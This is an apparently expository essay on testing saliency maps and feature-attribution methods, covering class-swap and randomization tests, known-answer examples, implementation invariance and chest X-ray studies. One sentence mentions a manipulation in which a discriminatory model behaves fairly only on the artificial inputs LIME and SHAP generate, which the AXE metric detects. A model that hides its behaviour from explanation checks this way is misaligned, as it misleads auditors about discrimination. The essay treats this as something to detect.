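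A substitute question is useful only if someone states it before looking at the map. Otherwise every map can be right about something, since even a list of input sizes correctly shows how large the inputs are. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) give a useful standard by treating an explanation as a statistic, a short numerical summary of a complicated function. A statistic has an interpretation if it makes an intuitive idea precise and the relation between the statistic and the idea is clear. For example, a counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would change the prediction, so the question it answers is obvious.

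Bordt and colleagues argue that many attribution methods lack an interpretation. They contrast these methods with the mathematical definitions of computability, which turned out to be equivalent. Attribution methods are all presented as measures of importance but give different results, so they can't all be making the same idea precise. This is right, but it doesn't follow that none of them has an interpretation. The gradient has a clear one as a rate of change, even though it is a poor definition of importance. Guided Backpropagation has no comparable definition apart from its own procedure, so anyone defending it has to supply one.

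Readers also need to know which question a saliency map answers. Bordt and colleagues point to p-values, which people often misread as the probability that a hypothesis is true, even when the calculation is correct. Readers can make the same kind of mistake with a map headed "Why the network predicted spaniel" if the method gives the same map for "Persian cat". Sarpong and Commey recommend publishing every heat map or ranking together with the assumptions behind it. If a map is valid only as an answer to a different question, the caption on the image itself should say so. A caption such as "Regions that excite the early layers; nearly the same for every class" would keep most people from mistaking the map for the reason behind a diagnosis.

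### A map that changes can still be wrong

An error in one map doesn't show that a competing map is correct. If a programming error reverses every sign in the gradient, the map for class A becomes (−2, 1) and the map for class B becomes (1, −2). These maps change between classes exactly as much as the gradient does, so the bound is zero. But each has an error of 4.47, more than twice that of Guided Backpropagation. The reversed gradient would pass a randomization test and a class-swap test as easily as the correct one.

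Methods without any such fault can also fail to give users the information they want. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024; preprint 2022) that, under two conditions, attribution scores can do no better than random guessing at revealing how a model behaves. The first is that the method is linear and complete (the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline), as Integrated Gradients and SHAP are. The second is that the class of possible models is moderately rich, which roughly means that a model can behave one way near the input and another way further off. Neural networks easily meet this second condition.

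Three functions of a single feature show how this happens. The baseline is 0 and the input is x = 2.

| Function | Integrated Gradients score | Slope at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1 | ½ |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 0 |
| 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | −1 |

All three functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. A user who knows only the score can't tell whether a slightly larger x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

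The argument from insensitivity also applies to Integrated Gradients. The slope differs between these functions but the score stays the same, so it doesn't measure the slope correctly. The score does correctly measure the total change from the baseline, which is 1 in every case. Defenders of Integrated Gradients can therefore reply, like defenders of Guided Backpropagation, that the method answers a different question. This reply is stronger for Integrated Gradients because the method's definition specifies that question, and anyone can check the answer by subtracting two outputs.

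The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. The gradient gives the right slope for all three functions, but it doesn't show that each of them has risen by 1. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that every Integrated Gradients map of a trained network is useless. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found nearly random results in experiments on images.

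How much a user can learn from a correct map depends on what they already know about the network. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) measures this by how many possible functions an explanation rules out. The common explanations are uninformative if the user makes only weak assumptions about the function or none at all, but they become informative if the user can assume that it is simple or robust. In the table, a user who knew that the function was a straight line could divide the score of 1 by the distance of 2 and get the slope of ½. But the paper also conjectures that explanations of this kind can be useful at every input only if the function was already simple.

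Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first decide exactly what they want to know, because evaluating the model repeatedly can then work better than an attribution method. To find out what a slightly larger x does, we can compute the output at x = 2.1. It is 1.05 for the first function, 1 for the second and 0.9 for the third.

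## Minimal tests that separate wrong from differently scoped attributions

Seven tests are enough to judge most saliency maps. Three change something that a correct map should respond to, three rely on examples where we know the correct scores in advance, and one checks that the map stays the same when the function does. No test applies to every map, because each assumes that the map is meant to answer a particular question.

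### Tests in which a correct map changes

The class-swap test should come first because it takes little compute and involves only the trained network. We compute the maps for two logits on the same input and compare them, keeping their signs. We also need evidence that the two logits depend on the pixels differently. To get this without relying on the gradient, we can cover one patch of the image at a time and record how far each logit falls. If the falls differ clearly and the maps don't, at least one of the maps is wrong about what counted for its class. The test applies only to maps meant to explain a particular class, so it is not evidence against a map of what excites the early layers.

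In parameter randomization, we replace the last layer's weights with random values, recompute the map and compare it with the original. We also need to check that the output changed, for example by running both networks on a few hundred pictures and correlating their values for the explained logit. If the correlation is still high, as it can be after randomizing a layer that a skip connection bypasses, a similar map doesn't show that the method is independent of the weights. If the correlation is low but the map is unchanged, the map doesn't depend on the randomized weights. This is an error only if the question the map is meant to answer depends on those weights, so the result should name the randomized layers.

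Label randomization requires training a second network on shuffled labels. The test applies when the question is what the network learned from the pairing of pictures and labels. Failing it is weaker evidence than failing the other two tests, since both networks may rely on the same strokes or edges. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) examined how shuffling labels or randomizing weights affected the overlap between the maps and boxes marking pneumonia on chest X-rays, which is more informative than similarity between maps.

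### Features that the network ignores

If a function doesn't depend on a feature, the feature's score should be zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, includes this as an axiom. Testing a method against it requires a network that provably ignores part of its input. The test applies only to attributions meant to describe the function itself. Observational Shapley values fail it without being wrong, because they measure what a feature reveals about the likely output.

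*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes DiFull, a version for pictures. The input is a grid of pictures of different classes. Each picture goes through the convolutional layers separately, and the weights from its features to the other pictures' classes are zero. Pixels outside a class's own picture therefore can't affect that class's logit, so giving them a nonzero score for that class is an error.

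*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) found that methods that work backwards through the weights score almost perfectly on DiFull, because the gradients for the disconnected pictures are zero. A method that hides random parts of the grid did worse, because pixels outside the connected picture share a mask with pixels inside it and get the same credit.

DiFull can't catch Guided Backpropagation or the z-plus rule, which multiply by the same zero weights. A harder version connects the feature to the output by two routes that cancel:

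f = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂)

The function ignores x₂. At the input (3, 2), the output is 3.

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1 | 1 |
| z-plus | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Guided Backpropagation and z-plus keep only the positive route. If we change the output weights of the cancelling pair from 1 and −1 to 10 and −10, the function stays the same, but z-plus now gives x₂ a score of 2.6 out of 3. Anyone can add such a pair to a trained network by copying a hidden unit twice and giving the copies opposite output weights.

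### A linear model with noise

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, tested explanation methods on a model with only two inputs. The quantity to predict, y, is part of the first input only, while noise ε is part of both:

x₁ = y + ε and x₂ = ε

The linear model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers y exactly. Its weights are (1, −1), so the gradient gives both inputs scores of equal size, although x₂ contains only noise.

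Kindermans and colleagues distinguish three things a method might show. The function is what the model does to the input, given here by the weights. The signal is the part of the input that carries y. The attribution is how much each part of the signal contributes to the output. For y = 1, the signal and the attribution are both (1, 0).

The weights depend mainly on the noise. If the noise enters x₁ with a minus sign (x₁ = y − ε), the model has to add the inputs instead of subtracting them. The table shows both cases for y = 1 and ε = 0.4.

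| | x₁ = y + ε | x₁ = y − ε |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1.4, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Correct signal and attribution | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (1.4, −0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| z-plus | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) |

The z-plus rule drops negative contributions, so it gets the first case right only because the noise happens to contribute negatively there. In the second case it gives 40% of the credit to noise, so a known-answer test needs more than one kind of noise.

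Kindermans and colleagues conclude that DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation and LRP do not give the correct explanation even for a linear model. This is right if the explanation is supposed to identify the signal. That is a fair standard for DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation, whose inventors wanted to show what had caused an activation. In a linear model, which has no ReLUs, both methods just return the weights. But the result does not count against the gradient as a measure of sensitivity, since raising x₂ by 0.1 in the first case does lower the output by 0.1.

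Their remedy is the pattern used in PatternAttribution, which is estimated from how each input varies with the output. It gives (1, 0) in both cases if the noise is independent of y. To see whether the problem occurs in deep networks, they estimated the signal for each unit of VGG-16, subtracted it from the unit's input and measured how well the remainder still predicted the unit's output. Random directions removed almost none of the information. The weights removed some in the first layer but did little better than random directions overall. Directions learned from data removed much more.

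PatternAttribution solves the linear problem but failed the tests by Sixt and colleagues on VGG-16. These results are compatible because a linear model has no later layers whose influence could be lost during the backward pass. A method for deep networks therefore has to pass both kinds of test.

### Planted causes

Planted causes, such as the backgrounds and watermarks in the earlier experiments, let us check saliency maps of deep networks against a known answer. We first have to confirm that the network uses the planted cause, for example by removing it and measuring how much the accuracy falls. If the network uses it but the map gives it no more weight than the rest of the picture, the map is wrong about what affected the output. The test applies only to maps meant to show that effect, and passing it doesn't show that a map depends on the later layers.

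Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they found that empirical evaluations could not separate errors in the attribution method from errors in the network or side effects of altering the image. Checking the network separately removes part of this ambiguity. A test also needs a correct answer that does not depend on a convention, so a network that computes min(x₁, x₂) is a poor test case. At (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it evenly, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

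### Same function, same map

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights. Sundararajan and colleagues require that a method give both networks the same map, a property they call implementation invariance. They argue that training may arrive at either set of weights by accident, so the explanation shouldn't depend on which one it was. Their example is this pair:

f = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

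g = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output zero. At (3, 1) both networks output 1, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for both. Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP and DeepLIFT give different attributions for the two networks.

For LRP, the result depends on how the rule treats the bias, the constant −1. If the bias receives no relevance, LRP-z gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. If the bias receives a share, LRP-z gives (3, −1) for both, which equals gradient times input. A report of this test should therefore state the exact rule, not just the name of the method.

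The test assumes the question is about inputs and outputs. Someone asking which internal route the network used can reasonably reject the requirement, because f and g subtract the 1 at different points. The caption then has to make clear that the map describes the implementation, since readers will otherwise assume a heat map over pixels describes the function.

### Two controls

A set of tests is useful only if it rejects saliency maps we already know are worthless. An edge detector and a random-number generator make good controls because neither uses the network.

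| Test | Edge detector | New random numbers each time |
|---|---|---|
| Class swap | Fails | Passes |
| Parameter randomization | Fails | Passes |
| Label randomization | Fails | Passes |
| Ignored features | Fails | Fails |
| Linear model with noise | Fails | Fails |
| Planted cause | Fails if the picture has other edges | Fails |
| Same function | Passes | Fails |

The edge detector passes the same-function test because its map is the same for all networks. The random map passes every test that only requires the map to change. With two features, it also gets both signs right about a quarter of the time, so the known-answer tests need many inputs or many features.

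A fake saliency method would be harder to detect if it seeded its random numbers with the network's logit. Its maps would be repeatable, change with the class and the weights, and be identical for two networks that compute the same function. It would fail only the tests with known answers, so sensitivity and invariance tests are not enough on their own.

Many published measures of explanation quality do not test for this kind of error. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications, sorts their measures into 41 groups, and classifies them by seven desired properties: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. An edge detector would do well on efficiency and continuity, because it runs quickly and its map hardly changes when the picture hardly changes. The paper also explains that plausibility is a poor guide, because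 when a map highlights something odd, the viewer can't tell whether the method is faulty or the network relies on the odd thing.

### From a question to a verdict

The tests fit into a short procedure:

1. Before looking at the map, state the quantity it is meant to measure, including the class and any baseline.
2. Work out which changes to the network would change that quantity and which would not. This determines which tests apply.
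3. Run those tests on many inputs, together with at least one known-answer test and both controls.
4. Call the map wrong about the stated quantity if it misses a known answer, or if it changes by much less than the quantity does. Call it differently scoped if it also measures some other quantity correctly, and somebody can define that quantity without referring to the method. If it passes everything, call it not yet refuted.

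The gradient is the easiest attribution to test. If the stated quantity is sensitivity, we can check the map by changing one pixel slightly and measuring the logit. This also detects the reversed sign that the sensitivity tests miss. If somebody claims that the gradient shows the signal, the linear model with noise is a counterexample. The map is then differently scoped, because it still measures sensitivity correctly.

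Gradient times input is often presented as the amount the output would fall if a feature were set to zero. This is exact for a weighted sum, but for 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 it gives 0 when the output would fall by 1, so the map is a wrong measure of that quantity in general. It correctly measures how fast the output changes when a feature grows or shrinks by a small percentage, so it too is differently scoped.

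Guided Backpropagation is wrong as a measure of both sensitivity and contribution. On VGG-16, its map stays the same when the last layer is random, and in the cancelling pair it assigns a nonzero score to a feature the network ignores. It can also assign zero to a feature that affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that in their network f, for x₁ above 1, the output falls steadily as x₂ rises from 0 to x₁ − 1, yet Guided Backpropagation gives x₂ a score of zero throughout because it blocks the negative signal.

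If Guided Backpropagation is used to show which parts of a picture excite the early layers, the class-swap and last-layer tests no longer count against it. Its map remains unrefuted for that question on VGG-16 until someone checks it against measured drops in early-layer activity. Calling the map differently scoped before then would be premature, because that requires evidence that it is accurate.

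The z-plus rule is wrong about how much each pixel contributed to a logit, for much the same reasons. Its map correctly gives the random-walk probabilities of Excitation Backpropagation, but only because those probabilities restate the procedure, so they don't satisfy the definition in step 4. A defender of z-plus still has to name something about the network that the walk's end points measure.

### Eight methods on chest X-rays

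Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran a battery of four tests on two sets of chest X-rays. One set had 10,675 images for detecting a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), with the exact area outlined. The other had 14,863 images for detecting pneumonia, with boxes around the affected areas. They trained Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 networks to classify the images and tested eight saliency methods:

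- **Localization:** how well the map picks out the marked area.
- **Randomization:** whether the map changes when the cascade has randomized the whole network.
- **Repeatability:** how similar the maps are for two networks of the same design, trained separately.
- **Reproducibility:** how similar the maps are for two networks of different designs.

Every method failed at least one test. The localization score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map.

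| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the marked areas in other images | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which scores whole regions of the picture, was the only method to beat a fixed map showing where the disease usually is. This is a good reason not to use saliency maps to locate disease, as Arun and colleagues conclude. The maps may still represent the networks correctly, because a network can classify an X-ray from something outside the marked area, and a correct map would show that instead.

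The randomization test sensibly passed a method if its maps for the trained and the random network were less alike than its maps for different X-rays were on average, over 50 random pairs. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. Guided Backpropagation passed on both, which need not contradict the 2018 results, because the test randomized every layer and Guided Backpropagation does respond to the early layers. XRAI failed on both, perhaps because the borders of its regions come from the image, as they do for LIME.

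Arun and colleagues also measured how well the random networks' maps located disease. For pneumonia, the trained network's maps were not significantly better than the random network's with either Guided Backpropagation (p = 0.6) or Integrated Gradients (p = 0.83), and both versions of SmoothGrad did better on the random network. Guided Backpropagation passed the randomization test because its map changed, but there is no evidence that training made the map better at finding pneumonia.

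The repeatability test assumes that two separately trained networks rely on the same evidence. Among the saliency methods, XRAI did best, with an SSIM of 0.64 on pneumothorax and 0.84 on pneumonia. An edge detector would score a perfect 1 because it ignores the network, beating even the network that Arun and colleagues trained to outline the pneumothorax, which scored 0.98. They acknowledge that the maps of two models don't have to agree. A low score is therefore a practical drawback for a doctor who wants stable maps, but it doesn't show that any of the maps is wrong.

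A later study, *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, subtly changed the images instead of the networks to test whether this could produce misleading maps. It used 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain scans, and the models included a research prototype from a commercial vendor. The study measured prediction-saliency correlation, and two radiologists also compared 270 pairs of X-rays. This kind of test suits a hospital that can't randomize a vendor's network. An edge detector would fail it whenever a change too small to affect the edges alters the prediction.

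### Random networks as a null hypothesis

The comparison between trained and random networks can become a proper statistical test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar result for AI, in which a simple classifier could partly predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of a BERT network with random weights.

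*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating a random network as the null hypothesis. For a saliency map, we could choose one number in advance, such as the share of the score that falls on the planted cause, and compute it for the trained network and for 99 random ones. If two of the random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.03. With only 19 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05.

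The null hypothesis determines what the test can show. Besides fully random networks, the paper suggests randomizing a single block or using partly trained networks. For a question about a class decision, the early layers should keep their trained weights while the later ones are randomized. Guided Backpropagation could score better on a trained VGG-16 than on fully random networks, because the trained early layers remove some of the background. But if the networks differ only in the last layer, its map is the same for all of them, so it could hardly score better on the trained one.

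The paper calls passing such a test a low bar. One of the remaining problems it lists is a mismatch between what a method measures and what someone claims based on it. A low p-value can't fix this mismatch, because even a gradient map that differs significantly from those of random networks measures sensitivity, not contribution.

### Telling equally accurate models apart

Comparing several trained models avoids an objection from Binder and colleagues, who asked why anyone should care about maps of random networks, which nobody uses. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) study groups of models that make similar predictions but may rely on different features. They argue that explanations should differ when the models' internal mechanisms differ. This comparison is parameter randomization with a second useful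 model in place of the random one. It matters to anyone choosing between a model that uses a protected attribute, such as race, and one that doesn't.

Rawal and colleagues show that common scoring rules can hide such differences even when the correct answer is known. For example, measures based only on ranks and signs give any explanation the same score for a linear model with weights (0.7, 0.3) as for one with weights (0.5, 0.3). Known-answer tests should therefore compare the sizes of the attributions as well as their order.

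AXE measures how well a simple classifier can recover a model's predictions from the features that an explanation ranks highest. It is designed for tabular data, not images. The paper that introduced AXE reports that it caught every case of a manipulation in which a discriminatory model produces non-discriminatory outputs on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create.

However, AXE can't take the place of the ignored-feature test. Suppose f = x₁ and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the data. An explanation that attributes the output entirely to x₂ gets a perfect score because x₂ predicts the output as well as x₁, even though the model never uses x₂. AXE therefore measures which features carry information about the output, much as observational Shapley values do. To find out whether a model uses a protected attribute or a close substitute for it, we have to change one while holding the other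 fixed.

### Checking the published verdicts

Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist includes a table of methods that have passed or failed the randomization tests. They list DeconvNet as failing and DeepLIFT and LRP-epsilon as passing, and for all three they cite only *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which is also their source for the tests. But Adebayo and colleagues tested none of these methods in that paper. They mention DeconvNet as the forerunner of Guided Backpropagation, and DeepLIFT and LRP-epsilon because both equal gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases.

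The verdicts are plausible. Sixt and colleagues tested DeconvNet and DeepLIFT and got the results in the table. They found that the closely related LRP-z also stays sensitive to the later layers. An inference from gradient times input would be weaker support because it holds only under the stated conditions.

The table also marks gradient times input and Integrated Gradients simply as passing, which hides their mixed results. To show those results, each entry would have to state which layers were randomized and whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions.
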